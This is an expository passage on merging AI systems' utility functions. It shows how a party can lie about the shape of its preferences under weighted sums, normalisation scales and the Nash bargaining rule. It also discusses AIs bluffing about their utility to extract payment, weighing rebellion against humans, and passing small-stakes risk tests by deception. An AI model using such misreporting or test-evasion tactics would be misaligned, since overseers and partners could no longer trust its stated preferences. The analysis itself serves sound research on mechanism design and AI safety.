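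When the size of the total is uncertain, the satiable AI resembles a creditor and the linear AI a shareholder. At a weight of 100, the satiable AI gets the first 4.6 units, and the linear AI gets nothing unless there are more. A reader of Yass's post suggests a similar trade, in which an agent with steeper returns gives up its share of small universes for a larger share of big ones. Yass gives the example of two friends, Amicus, whose utility is concave, and Vespasian, whose utility is convex. They will either both have 10 gold pieces or both have 40. Vespasian gives Amicus some gold if they have 10 each, and Amicus gives Vespasian the same amount if they have 40 each. If Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, Vespasian's is the square of his, and the gift is 5 pieces, both gain on average. Real differences in the shape of utility functions are therefore a reason to cooperate, and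 a party that lies about its shape gets the side of the trade that doesn't suit its actual preferences.

### How an unbounded claim decides the gambles

The child has to choose between risky plans as well as divide resources. Suppose it holds 100 units, 4.6 for the satiable AI, whose utility has a weight of 100, and 95.4 for the linear AI. The weighted sum of their utilities is 99 + 95.4, or about 194. The child can stake everything on a bet with a 1% chance of a million units and a 99% chance of nothing. A win would raise the sum to about 1,000,094, so the expected sum from betting is about 10,001. The child takes the bet, and the satiable AI's expected utility falls from 0.99 to about 0.01.

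The satiable AI can't block bets like this, because its term in the sum can never exceed 100. Any bet that gains the linear AI more than 100 units on average is worth taking, whatever happens to the satiable AI. Raising the satiable AI's weight to 10,000 only increases the prize needed. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a similar point about a single AI deciding whether to rebel against humans. If its utility has no upper limit, some possible prize would make it rebel, however generous and certain its wages are and however unlikely rebellion is to succeed.

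The satiable AI does slightly better if the child can stake part of what it holds. If the bet has a 1% chance of multiplying the stake by 1,000, each unit staked returns 10 on average, and the child keeps about 2.3 units for the satiable AI, enough for 90% of its maximum. If a win multiplies the stake by 10,000 instead, the child stakes everything.

Unbounded utility can also prevent the child from comparing plans. If a plan offers a half chance of 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on forever, each possibility adds 1 to the expected total, so the total is infinite. Any plan that offers a small chance of getting this one also has an infinite expected total. One reader of Yass's post thinks this may be the real problem with convex agents and notes that linear agents have it too.

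A satiable party therefore has a defensive motive to lie. If it expects the child to face enormous gambles, honestly reporting a limited appetite means giving up any influence over them. Claiming unbounded utility gives it influence, but not in favor of caution.

### What the lie costs the liar

The child has no information that the report was false, so it maximises the reported function. With one resource and no risk, this doesn't harm the liar, because both the true and false functions increase with the amount of the resource. When there is risk, the two functions can rank options differently.

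In the earlier example, the liar with true utility ln(1 + y) got 8 units by claiming linear utility against an honest AI with a weight of 3. Suppose the child can stake those 8 units on a bet with a 50% chance of returning 17 units and a 50% chance of returning nothing. The bet is worth 8.5 under the claimed linear utility, so the child accepts it. Under the liar's true utility, the bet is worth 1.45, while keeping the 8 units is worth 2.20.

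Even so, the liar is better off than if it had been honest, which would have left it with 2 units and a utility of 1.10. But a second bet on the same terms lowers its expected utility to 0.90, and each further bet lowers it again. When the weights are equal, a single bet can make lying worse than honesty. If the liar starts with all 10 units and the child stakes them on an even chance of 21, the liar's expected utility falls to 1.55, below the 1.79 it would have had by telling the truth.

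The lie can hurt the liar just as much when the child plans over time. Suppose the liar's utility adds up over two centuries, and resources saved for the second century grow by 1%. A child that believes the liar's utility is linear saves all 8 units to gain the extra 1%, which gives the liar a true utility of about 2.2. Spending half in each century would have given it about 3.2.

A lie about scale has no such cost, because reporting 10 ln(1 + y) doesn't misstate which bets the AI would turn down.

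A careful liar can reduce the damage by claiming linear utility up to 8 units and no gain beyond that. The child still gives the liar 8 units and now refuses to stake them on an even chance of 17, but it isn't cautious enough about losses. It wouldn't give up 1 unit to remove a 10% chance of losing all 8, because the expected loss is only 0.8 units, although the trade is worth making under the liar's true utility function. The liar also has to know the rival's utility function, the weights and the total to set the limit correctly.

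How much this matters depends on how many gambles remain after the merger. Readers of Yass's post disagree. One expects an AI with convex utility to keep betting until it has nothing left, with a probability above 99.9999%. Another points out that lotteries usually need someone to play against, and an agent that has secured everything has no opponent. A merged AI with no rivals might therefore face few bets on the scale of its whole wealth. It would still have to decide, for example, whether to send ships to distant galaxies that others may already occupy, and a false report of preferences would make it take too much risk in such decisions.

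Claims of convex utility are especially dangerous to the party that makes them. Another reader suggests that the owner of the last house could have offered the attacker a better deal, in which the attacker would have a one in seven billion chance of getting the house peacefully and would shut itself down in every other case. A truly convex agent would accept, and so would a child built on a false claim of convexity. The party that made the claim would then almost certainly lose everything.

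### Catching the lie

A rival that wants to test the reported shape of an AI's utility function has to use gambles. Watching whether a supposedly insatiable AI works less hard once it is rich won't expose a false report because, as Forethought explains in *Risk-Averse AIs*, diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply diminishing motivation. If the eleventh dollar adds more utility than the thousand-and-first, we can infer which gambles an agent prefers, but not how hard it will work for either dollar.

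The gambles also have to be large. Forethought describes an AI whose utility from wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.000001w). Offered a choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, it is almost indifferent, as a linear agent would be. But its utility has an upper limit, so it would give up a 50% chance of controlling the universe for a 51% chance of a few million dollars. A rival that tested it with bets of a few thousand dollars would conclude that its utility was linear. A deliberate liar could also pass such tests by accepting some small bets that it dislikes, since its losses would be small compared with the share of the universe it could gain.

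Forethought's own proposal to train AIs to avoid risk faces a version of this difficulty. Forethought suggests training them on gambles with prizes below $1,000, then checking whether their caution holds for prizes of up to $100,000. It admits that a huge gap would remain between those prizes and a real chance of taking over the world. In its initial experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. That result is encouraging for models with no reason to deceive the tester, but a party to a merger has such a reason.

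### Whether real appetites are linear

A claim of linear utility is harder to dismiss if many agents really have it, but everyday evidence mostly suggests that few do. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that most actors' marginal utility falls fairly quickly as they get richer, and think the same is plausible for power. They suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. A rich enough world could satisfy such wants cheaply. They estimate that if the world economy grew to 50–75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year.

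But wants that don't level off matter more as people get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could still reach an excellent future, argues that very rich people will spend most of their resources on the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns. Suppose someone's utility from x units of resources is ln(1 + x) + 0.001x. At 10 units, the linear part supplies about 1% of marginal utility, and at a million units it supplies 99.9%. They could refuse every even bet on a year's salary and still be nearly indifferent to even bets on galaxies. Yass similarly guesses that human utility might be convex at first, then concave, then linear once people have what they want nearby and begin to care mainly about the wider world.

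The wants that remain may be selfish. Forethought's examples include wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and collecting galaxies for their own sake. It estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people altruistic, though we can't infer from it whether their other wants are linear.

According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people with diminishing returns to resources will tend to trade uncertain resources in distant space for safe ones near Earth, and so end up with a small part of the total. If so, this selection effect could leave parties with linear utility in control of most resources by the time anyone discusses a merger, even if they began as a minority.

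There is even less evidence about AIs. Yass expects most agents to have diminishing returns, because they take the best opportunities first and those run out. But a designer might raise rewards for later improvements to keep a learning system working after the easy gains are gone, and that could push the system's utility towards convexity. Some readers doubt that this would happen, and Yass doesn't claim to know. A merging AI therefore can't reject a claim of linear utility just because it is unusual.

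### What linear parties can gain from a deal

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that whether people can compromise depends largely on how their utility grows with resources. In its example, most people want a good world by common-sense standards, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. This deal works because the majority's utility levels off as it gains resources. If the majority falsely claimed that its utility was linear in galaxies, the deal would look bad for it, and maximizing a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities might give one side everything.

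When both sides really have linear utility and want different things, Forethought expects little gain from trade unless they find a way to use the same resources that is good by both standards. For instance, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. Even then, Forethought notes in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, if two parties each own a galaxy and find a use that is nearly perfect for both, each can at most double its utility. To multiply everyone's utility by a hundred, a hundred parties would need a single use that was nearly perfect for all of them.

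Linear parties can do much better if they also share a goal. In the same article, a million people each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone cares about. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain. Maximizing an equally weighted sum would produce this outcome, because a galaxy of the shared good counts once for each of the million people. But if one person claimed to value copies of themselves two million times as much as the shared good, the child would fill every galaxy with copies of that person.

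### The price of an AI's cooperation

The shape of a party's utility function also affects how much it must get before it agrees to a deal. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI that could try to seize the universe and humans who would rather pay it not to. The AI thinks it has a 50% chance of success and would get nothing if it failed. If its utility is linear in resources, humans must offer it more than half the universe, even if the AI is certain they will pay. If it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay, they must offer more than 98% of the universe.

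Now suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which almost reaches its upper limit after a few hundred dollars. Success is worth at most 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. With a 51% chance of payment, the AI cooperates if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01w)) exceeds 0.5, and Forethought puts the necessary payment at about $394. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that equals about 10 cents a day. For the less cautious AI, with 0.000001 in the exponent instead of 0.01, the necessary payment is about $3.94 million.

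An AI that would settle for very little could bluff by claiming to have linear utility and demanding half the universe. Forethought doesn't discuss this bluff, though it considers the opposite one, in which an ambitious AI acts cautiously to get through training. By Forethought's numbers, the AI with a price of $394 would gain almost nothing by bluffing. That payment would give it 98% of its maximum utility, and it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. If demanding more made payment even slightly less likely, the bluff would leave it worse off.

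Suppose instead that an AI's utility rises slowly without limit, as ln(1 + x), where x is the number of units of resources it gets, and that the universe contains 10²⁰ units. If rebelling gives the AI an even chance of getting everything, rebelling has an expected utility of about 23. A guaranteed 10¹⁰ units, one ten-billionth of the total, has the same utility. If the AI convinces humans that its utility is linear and they give it half the universe, its utility is about 45. If they refuse, it can still rebel and expect 23. The AI therefore loses almost nothing from a failed bluff when the honest offer would have been only just enough to make it cooperate.

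Forethought recommends paying AIs tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly to allow for error in estimating how cautious they are. Generous offers would also make bluffing riskier. A payment of a thousand times the minimum would still be only a ten-millionth of the universe, but it would make the honest deal worth about 30 to the AI, so the AI would lose 7 if humans called its bluff and withdrew the offer.

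## Putting utilities on a common scale, and how false satiation beats it

Normalisation rescales every reported utility function to a common standard before the merger, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating its stakes, for example by multiplying its utilities by ten. But it also reverses which claims about the shape of a utility function help a party. When every function has to fit the same scale, a party does better by claiming to be easily satisfied than by claiming to always want more.

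### Three common scales

Suppose each party assigns a utility u to every option on an agreed list. The usual ways of rescaling those numbers are:

| Scale | Rescaled utility of option x | What all parties then have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (u(x) − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Worst option 0, best option 1 |
| Sum | (u(x) − lowest) / total of (u − lowest) over the list | Worst option 0, utilities add up to 1 |
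| Variance | (u(x) − mean) / standard deviation | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 |

The standard deviation measures spread. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If a party reports 10u + 3 instead of u, the 10 and the 3 cancel on all three scales.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) compare these scales. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh theories with different units, but the same mathematics applies here. They ask which scale gives every theory an "equal say". The next table applies their question to four parties choosing among ten options. It shows the gap between each party's best and worst option after rescaling, which is the most the party can add to or subtract from the case for any option.

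| Party's view of the ten options | Range | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good, five bad | 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| One best, one worst, eight midway | 1 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Nine good, one bad | 1 | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| One good, nine bad | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |

On the sum scale, a party that wants one particular option has nine times the influence of a party that wants to avoid one. MacAskill and colleagues reject the scale because it gives unequal influence to parties whose preferences are mirror images.

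Their objection to the range scale is that it favours parties that sort everything into two classes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The range scale makes lying under the absolutist theory as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one, so by that scale Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

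They prefer the variance scale and give two mathematical arguments for it. The first treats each theory as a point in a space with one dimension per option. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory. With ordinary distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. If distance instead means the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports the range scale. The second argument is that only the variance scale equalizes the expected gain, as each theory values it, from a tiny increase in that theory's weight.

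Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, is less convinced. In a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong points out that listing the same option twice changes the variance but not the range. If two versions of a plan differed only in the colour of the ink, counting them separately would change how much each party's wishes matter under the variance scale. Armstrong finds the range scale simplistic but thinks it has the best formal properties.

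### The case for the range scale

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that economists have proposed the range scale many times and criticised it almost as often. Adding utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive from axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with three or more options, any rule for combining people's rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator. One of these conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

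Dhillon and Mertens argue that anyone who wants to compare strengths of preference has to give up this condition. To learn that Ann prefers tea to coffee more strongly than Bob does, we have to bring in other options, for instance by asking what risk of getting nothing each would accept for a chance of tea. They therefore weaken Arrow's conditions and apply them to preferences over lotteries. The only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions is to rescale each utility function to run from 0 to 1 and add the results.

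This is a good argument for relative utilitarianism among parties whose preferences are known. It doesn't imply that they would report those preferences honestly.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects seven reasons why computer scientists normalise utilities. Some are matters of principle: the result no longer depends on arbitrary units, it reflects the fraction of their own maximum utility that people get, and everyone has an equal say. In some settings, a utility between 0 and 1 can also represent the probability that someone will like an item. The strategic reason is that under a plain sum, an agent who reports the highest utility for every item gets all of them. Aziz rightly claims only that normalising prevents "certain trivial manipulation actions".

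The other two reasons are technical. First, without normalisation, it is hard to prove that a practical method always gets reasonably close to the largest possible sum. Second, a method that gets close on a normalised scale also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the scale. If an outcome reaches 90% of the largest possible normalised sum, no alternative could give every party more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much utility, because its sum would then exceed the maximum. Multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't affect this guarantee, because each party compares the two outcomes in its own units.

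### Deciding what counts as best and worst

The range scale needs a best outcome. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if someone always prefers more consumption and there is no limit to how much they could have, no outcome is best, so the scale is undefined. Counting only what is physically available would fix this, but each party's influence would then depend on how much is available.

The satiable AI from the previous section, with utility 1 − e⁻ˣ, got nothing when its utility was added to a linear AI's at equal weights and without normalisation. If there are 1,000 units and both functions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, each unit is worth only 1/1,000 to the linear AI, and the satiable AI gets 6.9 units, enough for 99.9% of its maximum utility. This is a sensible result, since the linear AI still gets 993.1 units. But each unit adds less to the linear AI's scaled utility as the estimated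 total rises, so the linear AI has a reason to argue that the universe is small.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose one AI has a weight of 0.52 and gives plan X a utility of 10 and plan Y a utility of 9, while another has a weight of 0.48 and gives X a utility of 0 and Y a utility of 1. If these are the only plans, the range scale turns each AI's gap between X and Y into 1, and the child chooses X. Now add plan Z, which both AIs give a utility of 0. The first AI's rescaled utilities become 1 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0 for Z, while the second AI's utilities for X and Y stay the same. Y now wins by 0.948 to 0.52. An AI can therefore gain influence by adding options that its rival considers terrible. Armstrong worries that a scale anchored to the worst outcome is open to extortion.

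The parties could instead rescale for each decision, using only the options then available. But on the range scale, two options are then always a full unit apart, however little a party cares about the difference, so every choice between two options becomes a weighted vote. Suppose three AIs with equal weights rank three plans ABC, BCA and CAB. They vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two to one. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any scale in the family they study can lead to such cycles if it is reset for each decision. They recommend setting the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face, using its initial probabilities of facing them. Two merging AIs would have to agree on those probabilities before the child existed.

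### Claiming to be satisfied early

Suppose two AIs with equal weights divide one unit of a resource, with utilities reported on the range scale. Each AI's utility function is then 0 when it gets nothing and 1 when it gets everything. A curve that reaches 1 sooner must be steeper on the way up, and the child gives each bit of the resource to the AI whose curve is steeper at that point.

An AI that claims to be fully satisfied by a share c of the resource reports a utility that rises at a rate of 1/c until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If its rival honestly reports linear utility, which rises at a rate of 1, the AI gets the whole share c for any c below 1. For example, it gets 99% of the resource by claiming that 99% would fully satisfy it.

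A rival with diminishing returns keeps more, because its utility curve is steep when its share is small. Suppose both AIs truly have square-root utility and the rival reports this honestly.

| Liar's report | Liar's share | Liar's true utility | Rival's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (honest) | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Linear | 75% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Satisfied at 90% | 79.8% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
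| Satisfied at 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Satisfied at 70% | 70% | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The best claim is the largest c for which the liar's curve is at least as steep as the rival's when the liar has c and the rival has 1 − c. The slopes are equal at that point, so 1/c = 1/(2√(1 − c)), which gives c = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828.

No other report with diminishing or constant returns gets the liar a larger share. The slope of such a curve at any point is at most its average slope up to that point. The liar's reported utility rises by at most 1 between a share of 0 and a share of y, so the curve's slope at y is at most 1/y. Claiming satiation at y reaches this limit.

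The liar can do better still by reporting increasing returns. Suppose it claims that any share below 99% is worthless to it and that 99% is perfect. Giving the liar 99% and the rival 1% then yields a total of 1 + √0.01 = 1.1, while giving the rival everything yields 1, so the child gives the liar 99%.

Switching to the variance scale reduces the gain from exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Suppose the parties calculate the mean and standard deviation over all possible shares, weighted equally. Against an honest rival with square-root utility, a party that claims linear utility gets 62.5%, and one that makes the best claim of satiation gets about 73%. Against an honest rival with linear utility, a party that claims to be satisfied by a share c, for any c below 1, still gets all of c.

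Fleurbaey and Zuber propose fixing the slope of each utility function instead of its range. They choose units so that a little extra consumption is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. This works for unbounded utility, and it stops a party from making its curve steeper at that point by claiming early satiation. But a party can again gain by falsely claiming linear utility. If the poverty line is at a tenth of the resource and the rival has square-root utility, an AI that claims linear utility gets 90% of the resource and leaves the rival at the poverty line.

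False satiation hurts the liar if there turns out to be more of the resource than expected. Suppose the parties set the scale for 100 units, and an AI facing a rival whose utility is linear in the resource falsely claims that 90 would satisfy it. If the child later finds 1,000 units, the liar still gets 90 and the rival gets 910. The child would also turn down gambles that would be good for the liar, because the liar claimed to have no use for the winnings.

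### When both sides undercut

The rival can tell the same lie. If one AI claims to be satisfied at 90%, the other can claim 89%. This makes its curve slightly steeper, so it gets 89%. The first can then claim 88%, and each gains by going just below the other until both claim 50%. At that point neither gains by changing its claim, because an AI that claims 49% gets only 49%, and one that claims 60% still gets only the half that its rival leaves.

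Claiming to be satisfied at 50% is also safe. If the rival reports diminishing or constant returns, the slope of its reported utility can't exceed 2 once it has more than half, so the AI always gets 50%. The guarantee fails if the rival is allowed to claim increasing returns, because a rival that says it needs 99% still gets 99%.

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, proves a general version of this result. Any number of agents divide any number of commodities. Each agent reports a utility function, which must be increasing and concave (more is better, and returns never increase), and relative utilitarianism then determines the division. Sobel compares the outcome with a constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium. This is the outcome of an imaginary market in which every agent has the same amount of money, and prices are such that when each agent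 buys the best bundle it can afford, total purchases exactly equal the supply. "Constrained" means that no agent can plan to buy more of a commodity than exists.

Sobel shows that every such market allocation, calculated from the agents' true preferences, is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the reporting game, meaning that some set of reports produces it and no agent could do better by changing only its own report. Under further conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomises. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) had already shown that such allocations are equilibrium outcomes for two agents under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash product.

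The two-party case shows why a market appears. Suppose the rival claims to care only about the market value of its bundle and to be satisfied once it has half of the total. To take a bundle worth more than half, the liar would need a curve at least as steep as the rival's for every good in that bundle. A concave curve that steep would have to rise above 1, which the scale doesn't allow. So whatever the liar reports, it can't get more than half of the money would buy at market prices.

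In the earlier example of 100 star systems, half suit paperclips and half suit thumbtacks. With equal incomes, each AI buys the 50 systems that suit its product. Each product reaches 150 units, as in an honest merger, so mutual lying doesn't have to destroy the gains from specialisation.

Giving the parties equal incomes can lose a lot of total utility when their appetites really differ. Suppose one AI gets 99% of its maximum utility from the first tenth of a single resource and the last 1% at a steady rate from the rest. The other AI's utility is linear. If both are honest, relative utilitarianism gives them 10% and 90% of the resource, for utilities of 0.99 and 0.90. With equal incomes, each gets half, and their utilities are about 0.994 and 0.50. The first AI gains about 0.004, while the other loses 0.40. Equal division limits what a liar can take, but it ignores the information about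 appetites that made relative utilitarianism attractive.

### Scoring the compromise low

Many of the child's decisions will be between separate plans, where the equivalent lie is to claim that a compromise is worthless. Suppose two AIs have weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and the following true utilities, already on the range scale.

| | First AI's favourite | Compromise | Second AI's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
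| First AI (weight 0.52) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second AI (weight 0.48) | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, both honest | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.480 |
| Weighted sum, first AI reports 1, 0, 0 | 0.520 | 0.264 | 0.480 |

With honest reports, the compromise wins. If the first AI gives the compromise 0, its own favourite wins. A much smaller lie would also work, because any score below about 0.492 is enough. Detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.49 from the AI's choices would require very finely chosen gambles. The second AI cannot counter the larger lie, because its report can add at most 0.48 to any option's total.

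The larger lie, reporting 1, 0, 0 instead of 1, 0.5, 0, backfires on the variance scale. It has a wider spread, so the rescaling shrinks the first AI's numbers. The first AI's favourite then scores 0.13 and the second AI's favourite scores 0.20, so the first AI ends up with the plan it likes least. But it can still get its favourite on this scale by lowering the compromise from 0.5 to 0.49. An AI that knows its rival's report can calculate how much to exaggerate.

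In Nuñez and Laslier's model of large elections, the chance that a ballot changes the winner from one candidate to another is proportional to the difference between the scores it gives them. A voter's expected gain is therefore linear in each score, so voters exaggerate by giving every candidate either the highest or the lowest grade allowed. If they instead have a fixed number of points to distribute, they do best to give them all to one candidate, so in large elections this rule is strategically equivalent to voting for a single candidate.

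A voter might have true utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for three candidates and think every pair is equally likely to tie for first place.

| Scale | Honest ballot | Best ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sum | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Variance | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 |

On the variance scale, this voter does best by reporting honestly. Ballots with a fixed spread lie on a sphere, which has no corners to move to, and the best point on it matches the voter's real utilities. This fits Armstrong's report that Cotton-Barratt found the variance scale resistant to lying in some circumstances, if a party doesn't know what the others want. But if the voter learns that only the first and third candidates can win, the best ballot becomes 1.22, 0, −1.22. Armstrong adds that no scale can make lying pointless in every case, unless it makes one party a dictator or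 sometimes selects an outcome when another would be better for everyone.

### Evidence from the laboratory

*Preference Intensity in Positional Voting* (Mata Pérez, Laruelle and colleagues, 2014) tested how people respond to these incentives. Participants ranked three options under rules that award points for each place, including the Borda count, which with three options makes second place worth half as much as first. The experimenters varied the points for second place and the money participants received if their second choice won. Strategic misreporting fell as these points and payments increased. Outcomes were also more efficient in larger groups, where a single ballot is less likely to be decisive.

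Participants could move an option down the ranking but couldn't set its score directly, so the experiment tests lying about the compromise only indirectly. Still, the prizes had the effect one would expect from the example above. The first AI gains 0.5 by defeating a compromise worth 0.5 to it, and would gain only 0.1 if the compromise were worth 0.9.

### What a liar needs to know

The Adjusted Winner procedure, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed for dividing property between two people, shows how much lying on a common scale can depend on information. Each person distributes 100 points over the items, and each item goes to whoever gave it more points. The person who is ahead then hands over part of an item to make their totals equal.

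Suppose Ann's true points for a house and a boat are 75 and 25, and Bob's are 25 and 75. If both are honest, Ann gets the house, Bob gets the boat, and each has 75 points. If Ann knows Bob's numbers, she can report 26 for the house and 74 for the boat. She still wins the house, but her reported total is now far below Bob's, so Bob has to give her about a third of the boat. By their true values, she ends up with 83 points and Bob with 50.

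But if Bob actually gives the house 30 points and the boat 70, Ann loses the house by telling the same lie. She ends up with about two thirds of a boat, worth 17 points to her, instead of the 71 she would have got by being honest.

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure this kind of risk. They call a lie safe if it never leaves the liar worse off than honesty, whatever the others report, and profitable if it sometimes leaves the liar better off. Their measure is the number of other agents' reports someone would need to know to have a lie that is both safe and profitable. The larger the number, the harder the rule is to manipulate without risk.

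Maximizing a plain sum of utilities over indivisible goods gives each good to the agent who reports the highest value for it. An agent who reports the maximum permitted value for every good therefore wins everything it would have won by reporting honestly, and sometimes more.

If each agent's values must add up to the same total and there are at least three goods, the number of other agents whose reports a liar must know to lie safely rises to one. Suppose an agent's true values are 50, 30 and 20, and it reports 60, 20 and 20, lowering its second value to make room for the increase in the first. If a rival reports 0, 25 and 75, the agent wins only the first good, whereas it would have won the first two by reporting honestly. Hartman and colleagues prove that every lie carries this kind of risk when the liar knows nothing about the others.

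Knowing one rival's report can make a lie safe. If the agent knows that a rival will report 0, 55 and 45, it can't win the second or third good by being honest, so it can safely put all 100 points on the first. It gains if a third agent has put 70 there. A liar would need to know only one rival's report even in a merger of a hundred parties, though in a merger of two that is the only other report. These limits apply only to parties that refuse every risk of loss. An agent that maximises expected utility will tell a risky lie if the odds are good enough.

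With a single divisible resource, the range scale doesn't provide even this much protection. In the earlier example, two AIs have equal weights and one has square-root utility. If reports may not claim increasing returns, that AI's true curve is steeper than it needs to be over the first 17% of the resource, because a rival holding the other 83% can't report a slope above about 1.21. The AI can replace the first 68.6% of its curve with a straight line of that slope and report the rest truthfully. It still wins the first 17% against any rival, and from there to 68.6% its reported curve is steeper than its true one. Whatever the rival reports, the AI never gets less than it would by being honest. It gets 68.6% instead of 50% against an honest square-root rival, and 68.6% instead of 25% against an honest linear one.

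## The Nash product: why scale drops out and shape does not

Nash's bargaining rule removes arbitrary units by multiplying the parties' gains, instead of rescaling their utilities to a common standard and adding them. A party's gain is its utility from an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. The product of all the parties' gains is called the Nash product, and the parties adopt the agreement that makes it largest.

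Nash illustrated the rule with barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each assigns a utility to every item. Under the rule, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, the largest of any swap. Maximising the sum of their utilities would instead give each item to whoever reports the higher number for it. If the three items they value equally stay with their owners, Bill would get the pen, toy and knife for the book alone, gaining 18 while Jack gained nothing. If Jack then multiplied all his reported numbers by 3.5, maximising the sum would lead to a different trade, worth 7 to Jack and 6 to Bill in the original units, but the Nash rule would still pick the first trade.

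The proof takes two lines. If the first party multiplies its utilities by k, its utility at the disagreement point also becomes k times as large, so the product becomes

(ku₁ − kd₁)(u₂ − d₂) = k(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Every agreement's product grows by the same factor, so the agreement that had the largest product still has it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂), which is largest for the same agreement. Multiplying one party's utilities by k just adds log k to every agreement's total. Under this rule, a 1% cut in one party's gain is worth making if it raises the other's gain by slightly more than 1%, whatever units either party uses.

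### Where the product comes from

Nash did not start from the product. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the four conditions their modern names:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
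- Scale invariance: rewriting a party's utilities in other units doesn't change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement remains available, the parties still choose it.

The proof for two parties uses the graph of possible agreements from the first section. We choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). If an available point had coordinates adding up to more than 2, a lottery between it and (1, 1) with a small enough chance of that point would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest available product. So all the available points lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We then enlarge the set of options to a symmetric region with this line as its edge. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, (1, 1) is the solution for the larger region, and by contraction independence it remains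 the solution when the extra options are removed. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units.

A party's favourite outcome among those that leave the other party no worse off than disagreement must also lie on or below that line, so it is worth at most 2 to that party, compared with 1 for the Nash agreement. An honest party therefore gets at least half of the largest gain it could have had, whatever utility function its rival reports, provided that the disagreement point is correct and lotteries are available. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, credits Sobel with noticing how much this matters when parties lie. A weighted sum gives no such guarantee. In the earlier examples, one lie about shape left an honest party with none of the resource.

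Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Under it, a new option can't change the agreement unless the new agreement includes it, so an AI can't gain influence by adding a plan that nobody wants, as it did in the previous section. But Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky argued in 1975 that the best outcome each party could hope for should matter even if nobody chooses it. Their rule gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain and, like Nash's, is unaffected by changes of scale. A rule that equalises the gains themselves does depend on units, and it gives less to anyone who exaggerates their gains. In an example from Kıbrıs's survey, a party that doubles its reported payoffs under that rule gets a third of the disputed amount instead of half, because it appears to need less of it to gain as much as the other party.

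### Making a 60 to 40 bargain work

Two AIs with linear utility could not divide a single resource 60 to 40 by giving their child weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because the child gave everything to the party with the larger weight. In the Nash rule, bargaining power enters as exponents. If one unit is available and disagreement leaves both parties with nothing, the parties maximise

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4.

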